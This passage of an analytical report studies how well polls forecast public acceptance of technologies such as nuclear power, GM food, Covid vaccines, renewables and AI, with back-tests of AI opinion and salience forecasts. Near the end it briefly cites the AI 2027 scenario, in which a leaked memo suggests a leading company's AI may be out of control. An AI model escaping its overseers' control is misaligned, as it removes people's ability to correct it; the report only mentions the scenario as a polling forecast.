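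Widening party gaps are also common. In the 2019 Pew survey, the gap on whether banks help the country had grown from 13 points to 23 in two years, while the average of the two parties barely changed. On large corporations it had grown from 8 points to 28 in three years. Technology companies lost far more support than banks, but the party gap on them was only 10 points. Nuclear power has had a wide party gap for decades, and support has both fallen and risen in that time. Smith counted reversals across hundreds of series, but nobody has counted how often a gap like this comes before one, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

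**A large share of "somewhat" answers** should mean that many people could change their minds. In Gallup's polls on nuclear energy, the share who "somewhat" favoured or "somewhat" opposed it was between 49% and 60% in all seventeen polls since 1994. It was 51% in 2010, just before the long fall in support, and 49% in 2016, just before the recovery. The two highest figures, 60% in 2019 and 59% in 2005, came before changes of only 2 points in the next poll. Because the share was large in every poll, it can't help predict when support will reverse, though it may explain why support for nuclear power moves so much.

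Pollsters didn't offer a "somewhat" answer for alternative energy and technology companies. For vaccines, only 9% said "somewhat important" in 2019, so that answer gave no warning. On a different question that year, 46% of Americans were unsure whether some vaccines cause autism, which they don't. CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026) describes many people as still uncertain about such myths. Yet the share who believed in the link had risen only from 10% to 13% by 2024, so many people can be unsure for years without coming to believe the false claim.

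**Rising salience** came at about the same time as the reversal on renewable energy. The nearest measure of salience is Gallup's question on worry about the availability and affordability of energy. The share who worried a great deal rose from 22% in March 2020 to 37% in March 2021, and Pew found the drop in Republican support for solar and wind a month later.

Worry had also jumped by 8 points or more within a year in 2004, 2006 and 2011. After the first two jumps, support for nuclear power stayed between 53% and 56% until 2007. After the third, support for alternative energy fell from 66% to 59%, but it was above 66% by 2016. Opinion seems more likely to move when a subject is prominent, but prominence doesn't show whether the move will last or reliably predict its direction. Concern about climate change fell when the subject was prominent around 2010 and rose when it was prominent again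 during Trump's first term.

**A new harm to identifiable people** gives opponents someone to point to. Between Gallup's 2019 and 2024 polls, employers dismissed workers who refused the Covid vaccine, and the share of Americans who thought government should require childhood vaccination fell from 62% to 51%. The fall is consistent with a reaction against compulsion, but nobody has shown that the dismissals caused it. For renewable energy, the best candidate is the Texas blackout of February 2021, which some Republican politicians blamed on frozen wind turbines. It happened two months before Pew's poll, but support fell nationally, not just in Texas. The Cambridge Analytica affair had millions of victims, but few of them could have named a way it harmed them.

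Wind power also shows that a technology's local drawbacks often don't affect wider opinion. People living near turbines had put up with the noise and the altered landscape for decades, yet the share of Americans wanting more emphasis on wind held at 70% or 71% in Gallup's polls from 2013 to 2019. A drawback that opponents can point to may matter nationally only after a political party takes up the complaint.

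### Are turning points explained only afterwards?

A sceptic can fairly object that all three explanations are hindsight. There is always a scandal, a distrusted agency or a politician attacking something, and if opinion falls, commentators can pick any of these as the cause. They would not now cite party cues to explain Republican views on wind power if Republican support had held. Trump was attacking wind power long before that support fell. In 2019 he claimed that turbine noise caused cancer, and a year later 75% of Republicans wanted more wind power.

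Pollsters' comments at the time support the sceptical view that reversals are hard to see coming. In March 2016, Gallup thought a bipartisan coalition for alternative energy could form, because a majority of Republicans favoured it for the first time. Nine years later 17% did, though the 2016 figure, unlike the later one, includes independents who lean Republican. After its 2019 vaccine survey, Gallup wrote that public awareness campaigns appeared to be working, but warned that doubts about whether vaccines cause autism could reduce vaccination.

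Forecasters who try to predict reversals early also raise false alarms. Pew Research Center's *Public Puts Priority on Developing Alternative Energy Sources* shows that the share of Americans putting alternative energy first fell from 63% in 2011 to 47%, nearly as large a drop as Gallup recorded after 2018. Within months the share had recovered to 54%, and the lasting decline did not begin until after 2020.

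One published forecast predicted a reversal before it happened. In 2020, before the presidential election, the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, argued in *Beyond Thermostatic Response* that record concern about climate change would wane under a Biden presidency. It cited the period after Barack Obama's election in 2008, when several of Gallup's measures of climate concern fell by nearly 10 points on average in two years. Anthony Leiserowitz, who leads the Yale climate surveys, thought instead that public opinion had changed fundamentally.

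Support for solar and wind did start to fall within months of Biden taking office, but this was only a partial success for the forecast, which was about climate concern, a related but separate attitude. The timing also fits the theory better than the details do. Democrats' worry about warming fell from 58% to 36% in the four years after 2007, even faster than Republicans', but Democratic support for more wind power slipped only from 91% to 87% between 2021 and 2025. Support for renewables also had not recovered a year into Trump's second term.

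A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have written that Republican support for renewables would probably fall if a Democrat won, and could have said when, because the election date was known. The theory didn't predict the size of the fall, which was 11 to 13 points in the first year and more than 20 in five years, or give any reason to think it would outlast the presidency that set it off.

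## Do stated attitudes predict what people use, buy or allow?

An accurate forecast of poll results can still be wrong about public acceptance, because people don't always act on the views they give pollsters, and governments don't always follow those views.

### Using chatbots while worrying about AI

Americans have taken up AI chatbots such as ChatGPT without becoming less worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 33% used chatbots in 2024 and 49% in February 2026, including 24% who used them every day. In Pew's surveys, the share more concerned than excited about AI was 51% in 2024 and 52% in June 2026.

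Pew changed its question on chatbot use between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, while the 2026 figure is for people who say they use them. The older wording also includes people who tried ChatGPT once and stopped, so the change probably doesn't explain the rise.

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, but the rise was a poor predictor of use. The share of Americans using ChatGPT grew from 18% in 2023 to 23%, 34% and 44% in the next three years.

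Concern has also moved in opposite directions in different age groups while the national figure has stayed steady, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 42 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 59 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 61 | 59 |

Concern grew most among the youngest adults, even though people under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Similarly, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Using chatbots may have reassured some people aged 50 to 64, but if so, it should have reassured young people too.

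Use and worry can rise together because someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still think its spread is bad for the country. In Pew's survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. But when Pew asked about people's own productivity, 30% of all adults, or about three in five chatbot users, said chatbots helped, while 5% of all adults said they hurt.

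Surveys of use have their own measurement problems. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. That is 16 points above Pew's figure for people who use chatbots at all, so the two surveys must differ in their definitions or samples. Of the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers.

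Comparing countries doesn't produce a simple rule either. Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighs concern across these countries. But among adults who had heard of AI, 74% in the United States said it made them feel worried, followed by 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada and 63% in the United Kingdom, according to Gil (2026), in *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*. Seven of the eight most worried countries were wealthy Western ones.

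Many people in these countries use AI every day, including 29% of Canadians. But Singapore had the highest daily use, at 46%, and 77% of Singaporeans who had heard of AI expected it to help their country, compared with 36% in the United States. Income may account for some of the link between use and worry. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing ones. Richer countries are also consistently more pessimistic about AI's effects, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*. Use and worry could therefore go together across countries even if neither caused the other.

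Within a country, by contrast, frequent users usually worry less. The difference is small in the United States, where Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 68% of daily users were worried, only 6 points below the figure for everyone who had heard of AI. Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that Gallup doesn't know whether experience with AI makes people more comfortable with it or comfortable people use it more.

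### Buying GM food

For GM food, researchers have compared what people say with what they choose when they expect to pay. They set up roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand and five European countries, each visited by about 450 customers. Every stall offered the same kind of fruit under three labels: organic, low-residue local produce, and "100% spray-free, genetically modified". None of the fruit was genetically modified, and staff told customers so after they had chosen, just before they paid.

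The researchers changed the prices during the experiment. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that when all three kinds cost the same, the fruit labelled GM took around 20% of the European market, not far from the 27% of EU citizens who supported GM food in the 2005 Eurobarometer. When the GM fruit was 15% cheaper and the organic fruit 15% more expensive, the GM share rose to 43% in Sweden, 36% in Germany, 33% in France and 30% in the United Kingdom. Belgium was the exception, and its stall was the only one selling imported fruit.

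When the researchers gave people a questionnaire with the same labels and prices and photographs of the fruit, only 31% in Sweden and 12% in Germany chose the cheaper GM fruit. The German questionnaire understated the GM share by two-thirds. The first comparison, in New Zealand, had also shown a large gap, which the researchers suspected came from questioning tourists instead of people who shop at fruit stalls. They repeated the comparison with customers leaving real fruit shops and found the same gap.

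The researchers think people reject GM food in surveys because buying it carries a social stigma, while price and quality matter more at a stall. Alternatively, a 15% discount may mean little to someone who isn't about to pay. Both explanations imply that polls underestimate purchases of a disputed product that is cheaper or better. But the experiment tested a single purchase of a summer treat, and the GM fruit was labelled as free from pesticide sprays, a benefit most GM foods lack. People might not buy GM food every week on the same terms.

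According to *Do Political Attitudes Affect Consumer Choice?*, people across the Swiss political spectrum resent GM organisms in food and farming, and in 2005, 56% of voters backed a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. Yet when researchers sold clearly labelled organic, conventional and real GM maize bread side by side, the GM bread made up 20% of sales, and 23% of shoppers bought at least one GM loaf. Total sales were about 30% higher when GM bread was on offer than when only the other two were. These sales are compatible with the vote, because a baker can do good business with a fifth of shoppers even if most voters oppose GM crops.

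Other work on labels gives mixed results. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students chose from 64 foods, half of them labelled as either containing GM ingredients or free of them. The labels made no clear difference to the choices, even among students who thought GM food dangerous. But UNSW BusinessThink's *GMO food labelling* describes research in which labels reduced the market share of GM foods, and mandatory labels reduced it more than voluntary ones. In *How labeling of genetically modified foods affects consumers’ purchase intentions*, an experiment on stated intentions, a GM label lowered willingness to buy and a "non-GM" label raised it by slightly more. A label can reduce sales and still leave many buyers, so these results don't necessarily conflict with those from the stalls.

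Europeans also consume large amounts of GM crops indirectly. The EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, more than 60 kg per person, and less than 15% of it is certified GM-free. Meat and milk from animals raised on this feed need no GM label, so most shoppers have no occasion to object. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, whose author works for a Swiss industry association, attributes the near absence of GM food from European shops more to retailers' decisions than to consumers' refusal. The stalls give this some support, but a supermarket chain has to consider campaigners as well as the fifth of customers who might buy GM food.

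### Vaccination against Covid

Intentions to get a Covid vaccine changed a great deal before vaccines were available. Pew found that 72% of American adults would definitely or probably get vaccinated in May 2020, 51% in September and 60% in November. In August 2021, 73% said they had received at least one dose. A no-change forecast from November would have been 13 points too low. A straight line through the May and November figures gives about 44%, which is 29 points too low. The May figure was off by only one point, but nobody in November had any reason to prefer it.

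The September low came during an election campaign in which people worried that politicians were rushing the vaccine, and intentions recovered after the companies announced good trial results. At the time of the May and September polls, nobody yet knew the vaccine's effectiveness, side effects or arrival date.

Once the vaccine existed, individual answers predicted behaviour much better. KFF asked adults about their vaccination plans in January 2021 and surveyed the same people again in June. The table shows the share giving each answer in January multiplied by the share of that group who had received a dose by June.

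| Answer in January 2021 | Share of adults (%) | Vaccinated by June (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already vaccinated | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| As soon as possible | 41 | 92 | 38 |
| Wait and see | 31 | 54 | 17 |
| Only if required, or definitely not | 20 | 24 | 5 |
| Total | | | 65 |

KFF's June survey found that about 65% of adults had received a dose. People with firm plans mostly did as they said, but about a quarter of those who had been reluctant or opposed also got vaccinated. The "wait and see" group split almost evenly between getting vaccinated and not. A forecaster who left that group out would have predicted 47%, and one who assumed they would all get vaccinated would have predicted 78%.

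This suggests that multiplying the share of people who give each answer by the fraction who acted on that answer last time could turn a poll into a forecast of behaviour. But the rates in the table became known only in June. For a new technology, a forecaster has to borrow rates from an older product and hope that hesitant people behave the same way.

### Which questions come closest to behaviour

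Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies that measured people's attitudes and later observed what they did. The average correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a population has a favourable attitude and half goes on to act, this correlation means that about 69% of the favourable people act and 31% of the others do.

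Asking people what they intend to do predicts their behaviour better than asking how they feel. *The Theory of Reasoned Action* (Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw, 1988) found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. If half of people intended to act and half did act, a correlation of that size would mean that about 77% of those who intended to act did so, against 24% of the rest.

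How closely the question matches the behaviour also matters. In *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked 244 women four increasingly specific questions and checked two years later whether they had used birth control pills.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
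| Using birth control pills in the next two years | 0.57 |

Most long-running survey questions about technology resemble the first or second row. "Are you more concerned or excited about AI?" and "Do you favour nuclear energy?" mention neither an action nor a date. Pollsters keep asking general questions because the same words still make sense twenty years later, whereas a question about a particular product soon goes out of date. The series that are easiest to extrapolate are therefore often the least closely tied to behaviour.

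People's attitudes towards something predict their behaviour better when they have direct experience of it. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, combined results from 128 experimental conditions and found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were easy to recall and stable over time. People with direct experience recalled their attitudes more easily. This is a reason to trust what people say about driver-assistance systems they already use more than what they say about robotaxis they have never seen.

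A high correlation between what people say and what they do shows who is likely to act, but not how many people will. If everyone in a survey overstated their chance of buying a product by 20 points, the keenest respondents would still be the most likely to buy, but the sales forecast would be 20 points too high. To get the total right, a forecaster also needs some record of past behaviour.

Changes in attitude also lead to smaller changes in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, reviewed 47 experiments that changed what people intended to do. Intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Most of these experiments concerned personal habits such as exercise, so the ratio may not hold for technology. Still, forecasters should not assume that a 10-point rise in enthusiasm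 will bring an equal rise in use.

### Why majorities and political decisions come apart

Better questions help less with political permission, because no single person's behaviour decides it. A power plant or a new crop needs the consent of several bodies, and opponents can usually stop it by winning at just one. Suppose a project needs approval from a local council, a national regulator and a court, and has an 80% chance at each. If the decisions are independent, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A national poll may help estimate one of these probabilities but not the others. This is a problem for American reactors because fewer people want one in their own area than favour nuclear energy in general. Developers of data centres have met similar local resistance.

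Sometimes the people most affected by a decision have no say in it. Romanian farmers grew GM soya on 68% of the country's soya area in 2006. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU the next year, because the EU had not authorised the crop for growing, and the country's total soya area shrank by 70% within two years.

Even a direct vote can differ sharply from an earlier poll. In September 2012, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% of California voters favoured a ballot measure to require labels on GM food, and 25% opposed it. Food and seed companies then spent about $45 million opposing the measure, several times what its supporters spent. In November, 51.4% voted no. Most voters had probably thought little about labels before the advertisements began.

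Germany's exit from nuclear power shows the effects of organised minorities and the order in which decisions are made. In 1975 thousands of protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the reactor was never built. The movement that grew out of such protests helped found the Green party in 1980. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power.

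In 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. When the Fukushima accident happened a few months later, Merkel suspended the extension within days and had the oldest reactors shut down. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state that conservatives had run for 58 years. In June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. At that moment, public feeling, the prominence of the issue and the parties' interests all favoured closure.

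Opinion then shifted, but the closure date stayed the same until Russia cut gas supplies in 2022. In August that year, the polling firm Infratest dimap found that only 15% of Germans wanted to shut the last three reactors on schedule, while 41% wanted to run them for a few more months and 41% wanted to use nuclear power for longer. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled a dispute within his coalition by ordering the reactors to run until 15 April 2023. In the month they closed, the same firm found that 59% thought the nuclear exit was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

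German opinion of nuclear power recovered between 2011 and 2023, but the reactors still closed. Extrapolating the hostility of 2011 would have given the wrong forecast for opinion but the right one for the closure. A forecaster who correctly predicted the recovery could have expected the reactors to survive, and so been wrong about the outcome that mattered most to the industry.

The order of events explains much of this. In September 2021, five months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans elected the parliament that would make the final decision, and few of them were voting about nuclear power. The Greens won only 14.8% of the vote, but the coalition could not govern without them, and about four in five of their supporters still thought the exit was right in April 2023. The operators had also spent a decade preparing to close the plants. They had not ordered new fuel, and in 2021 the government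 had agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. By 2022 majority support in a poll could delay the closure, but reversing it would have required new fuel, staff and safety reviews as well as a change of law.

In August 2022, 41% of people wanted a few extra months before closure, which is close to what happened, and another 15% wanted no extension. Together they made up a majority, so it would be too simple to say that the government ignored the public. The later poll asked whether leaving nuclear power was right, a broader question than when to switch off three reactors. A forecaster would have drawn opposite conclusions about what the public would allow from the two polls, which were eight months apart.

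The conservatives returned to power in 2025 after criticising the closure. In a survey that spring for the price-comparison site Verivox, 55% of Germans favoured a return to nuclear power and 36% opposed it. The conservatives again needed the Social Democrats as partners, and their coalition agreement contained no plan to restart the reactors.

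## How have forecasts of opinion on AI fared so far?

Pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about AI for about five years, long enough for short back-tests. A few forecasters have published numerical predictions of opinion on AI before the polls came in, which almost nobody did for nuclear power or GM food. One batch of those predictions has now reached its target date.

### One jump and three flat years

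Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full answers, in percent, to its question on whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

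A forecaster who assumed no change in December 2022 would have predicted that concern would still be 38% the following summer, 14 points too low. Extending the trend would hardly have helped, because concern had risen by only one point since 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days before the December survey began, and concern jumped over the next eight months. ChatGPT and the news coverage around it are the obvious explanation, although Pew's figures can't prove it. Most of the newly concerned seem to have had mixed feelings before, since the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, while the share who felt more excited fell by 5.

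By the summer of 2023 the series had three readings, enough for the standard back-test. If time is counted in calendar years, concern had risen by 7.5 points a year.

| Forecast for | Actual | No change | Straight line | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 | 52 (+1) | 59.5 (+8.5) | 59.5 (+8.5) |
| 2025 | 50 | 52 (+2) | 67 (+17) | 66.6 (+16.6) |
| 2026 | 52 | 52 (0) | 74.5 (+22.5) | 73.1 (+21.1) |

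A least-squares line fitted to all three readings, instead of starting from the last, gives 57%, 65% and 72%. It still misses 2026 by 20 points. A forecaster who left out the 2021 reading because its wording was different would have done much worse, predicting 94% for 2026.

The share of people excited about AI fell by 4 points a year from 2021 to 2023. Extending that trend in a straight line gives an impossible −2% for 2026, when the actual share was 9%.

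A forecaster who used each reading of concern to predict the next would have missed by 1, 14, 1, 1 and 2 points. The average miss was 3.8 points, which is not close to any of them. Opinion on this question barely changed in most years and changed a lot in one, so accurate forecasts over three quiet years are weak evidence about the chance of another jump.

Pew also changed its method slightly around the time the series leveled off, adding some telephone interviews to surveys it had run entirely online until June 2024. Most people still answer online, so the change probably made little difference.

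### What the flat total hides

After 2023, concern rose in some age groups and fell in others, so each group needs its own back-test. For every survey, McClain and Park report the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited. The last two columns show forecasts for 2026 based on the readings for 2021 to 2023.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | No change | Straight line |
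|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 | 42 (−13) | 58.5 (+3.5) |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 | 48 (−3) | 69 (+18) |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 | 59 (+12) | 86 (+39) |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 | 61 (+2) | 88 (+29) |

The no-change forecast was exactly right for the whole population in 2026 partly because its errors for different age groups offset each other. It was 13 points too low for the youngest adults and 12 points too high for people aged 50 to 64. The straight line came close only for the under-30s, and partly by luck, since two years earlier it had been 8.5 points too high for them. Each age group's sample is much smaller than the full survey, so changes of a few points from one year to the next may be noise, but a rise of 16 points in two years is too large to be noise.

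A forecast based on cohort replacement would have gotten the direction of change wrong. In 2021 the oldest adults were 12 points more likely than the youngest to be concerned about AI, which implied that national concern would fall slowly as younger cohorts replaced older ones. Instead, young adults became worried too, and by 2026 the gap was 4 points.

Fear for jobs may explain some of this. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But the share also rose from 69% to 72% among people aged 50 to 64, whose general concern fell 9 points over the same two years.

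The parties have also changed places. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Between 2023 and June 2025, concern rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats and fell by 9 points to 50% among Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). Concern had gone from 13 points higher among Republicans in 2023 to 7 points higher among Democrats, while the national total was 52% both times. A forecast that the party gap would stay the same would have been wrong about which party was more concerned.

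The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025, between those readings, and people may worry more about a technology when the other party is responsible for controlling it. Two months later, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt about government regulation as a reversal. But party control doesn't explain why Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president.

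Concern about AI among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, an average of 5 points a year. Extending that trend in a straight line would have predicted 56% for 2026, which was the actual figure. But that forecast covers only one year, and a forecast of no change would have missed by just 5 points.

### Where other American polls moved

Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare. Outside Pew, the most useful American series is Gallup's survey with Bentley University, which asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

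Extending the fall from 2023 to 2025 gives a forecast of 26.5% for 2026, and assuming no change from 2025 gives 31%. The actual figure was 39%, so the forecasts were 12.5 and 8 points too low. Among adults under 30, the share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Extending the change from 2023 to 2025 gives 39% for 2026, and assuming no change gives 36%, but the actual figure was 47%. Both methods underestimated how fast young people were turning against AI.

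Pew's question stayed flat through all of this, and so gives a different picture of the past year from several others.

| Share of Americans (%) | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50 (2025) | 52 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64 (2024) | 71 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31 (2025) | 39 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73 (2025) | 79 |

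On a separate Gallup question, the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose 7 points in a year to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports growing worry, based on a September poll.

The difference is partly because Pew asks which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened gives the same answer both times. Concern could therefore deepen for years among half the population without changing Pew's figure. The questions about jobs also measure a prediction rather than a feeling, so a person can come to expect more job losses without changing their mind about whether AI is good overall. That may be why the answers to Pew's two questions,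 asked of the same people, changed so differently between 2024 and 2026.

Results also depend on whether a survey offers a middle option. Roser compared five American surveys, all with randomly recruited samples. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 52% chose "equal amounts", 39% chose the harmful side and 9% chose the good side. Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March without a middle answer, and found 55% expecting more harm and 34% expecting more good. The positive share was almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll, although the surveys were less than two months apart. A forecaster who treated the two polls as a trend would conclude that enthusiasm for AI had collapsed in the spring of 2026.

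All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so the wording affects the size of the majority but not which side it is on. Roser also notes that the ratio of concerned to excited people in Pew's series has grown from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. Nearly all of that growth came by 2023, when the ratio was 52 to 10.

The party gap also depends on the question. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than three times Pew's. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which probably narrows its gap. YouGov also asked about intensity, and the parties may differ more on that.

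Several other American polls can't support a back-test yet. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A single poll can't show whether that share is rising or falling. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked some AI questions twice, four months apart, and 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents in its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) had also answered the earlier survey. Re-interviewing the same people makes small changes easier to detect, but two surveys in one year are too few to establish a trend.

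### The AI Digest survey

The first forecasts of opinion on AI to reach their target dates were about its salience, or how much the subject matters to people. Every month Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country and groups their answers into categories. Answers about AI fall under "advancement of computers/technology".

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly reached through its newsletter and social media, to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (AI Digest, 2025). Among other things, they predicted what percentage of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's top problem by then. The share was below 0.5% at the time of the survey, and the median forecast was 2%.

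Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. It puts the result at about 0.6%, averaged over several months because single readings this small are unreliable. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% would be only six respondents.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Share (%) | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | 2 | +1.4 |
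| Student group on Metaculus, February 2025 | 1.24 | +0.6 |
| Metaculus, latest estimate | 1.15 | +0.5 |
| No change from late 2024 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The two middle rows come from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* shows the general estimate, and ten forecasters in a question run for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team made the other forecast. All three published forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The median forecaster expected the share to more than quadruple, but it rose by about half. That is a miss of 1.4 points, which would be excellent on a question that splits the public evenly.

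Slower-than-expected AI progress doesn't explain why the respondents were wrong. Their median forecasts for two difficult tests of AI ability, one in machine-learning research and one in mathematics, were almost exactly right. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Yet the public still rarely named AI as the country's main problem.

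Epoch AI offers several reasons for the overestimate. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make AI a higher priority for the public. Others probably chose a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought. Epoch AI also suggests that technologists tend to overestimate how important their technology is to other people. These forecasters had more reason than most to do so, since half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

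They also had less past data than for the AI tests. The share had always rounded to zero, so there was no trend to extend, and a forecast of 2% had to come from a theory about what the public would notice. Forecasts based on theory alone also did badly in the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments.

The forecasters' ranges were better than their central estimates. Of the 111 people who gave a valid 80% range for this question, 73% had the result inside it, which is slightly overconfident but much better than the 58% on the revenue question.

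### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

Two more ambitious predictions are still open. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In it, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, after a leaked memo reveals that a leading company's AI may be out of control. The scenario describes one possible future in detail rather than an average of many, so a lower figure in 2027 would not by itself show that its authors had misjudged the odds.

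In June 2025 Metaculus opened a question about January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025). The combined estimate was 19.3% from 136 forecasters in August 2025 and 11.7% from 96 forecasters by July 2026. Some of the drop may come from people leaving the question instead of changing their minds. The August 2025 estimate was also close to the figure in *AI 2027*, which many of the forecasters had probably read, so the two were not necessarily independent.

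The reasons Metaculus lists for a low number nearly amount to a forecast of no change. It notes that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of AI news, and that even the largest issues get modest scores, with immigration at 14% and inflation at 9%. An estimate of 19.3% would have put AI above both.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that fewer than 0.5% of respondents named the advancement of computers and technology from May to July 2026, and 1% did in August, September and October. Three consecutive readings of 1% are modest evidence of a real increase, though each represents about ten people in a poll of 1,000.

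The share would have to double about every four months from October 2026 to January 2028 to reach the latest Metaculus estimate, and about every three months to reach the *AI 2027* figure. It is already below most paths to the early Metaculus estimate. If it had grown at a constant percentage rate from 0.5% in June 2025 towards 19.3% in January 2028, it would have passed 3% by October 2026. But salience may not grow at a constant rate, and the leak in *AI 2027* is the kind of event that would make it jump. The low readings so far are evidence against a gradual rise but don't rule out a sudden one.

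Gallup's open question may also miss some worry about AI. A person who fears that AI will take their job can answer "unemployment" or "the economy", and Gallup would count the answer under that issue. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that in October 2026 the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities for the midterm elections.

AI gets a far larger share when people choose their concerns from a list. The British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries to rank their concerns for the next five years, and just over a third put AI development among the top ones, ahead of immigration and energy security, as GZERO Media (2026) reports. These respondents were reminded of AI by the list, could choose several concerns, and were asked about the future. Gallup's respondents have to think of AI unprompted, as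 a problem facing the country today. Depending on the question used, a forecaster could accurately report that AI is a top concern for a third of people or for one in a hundred.

### Trends in other countries

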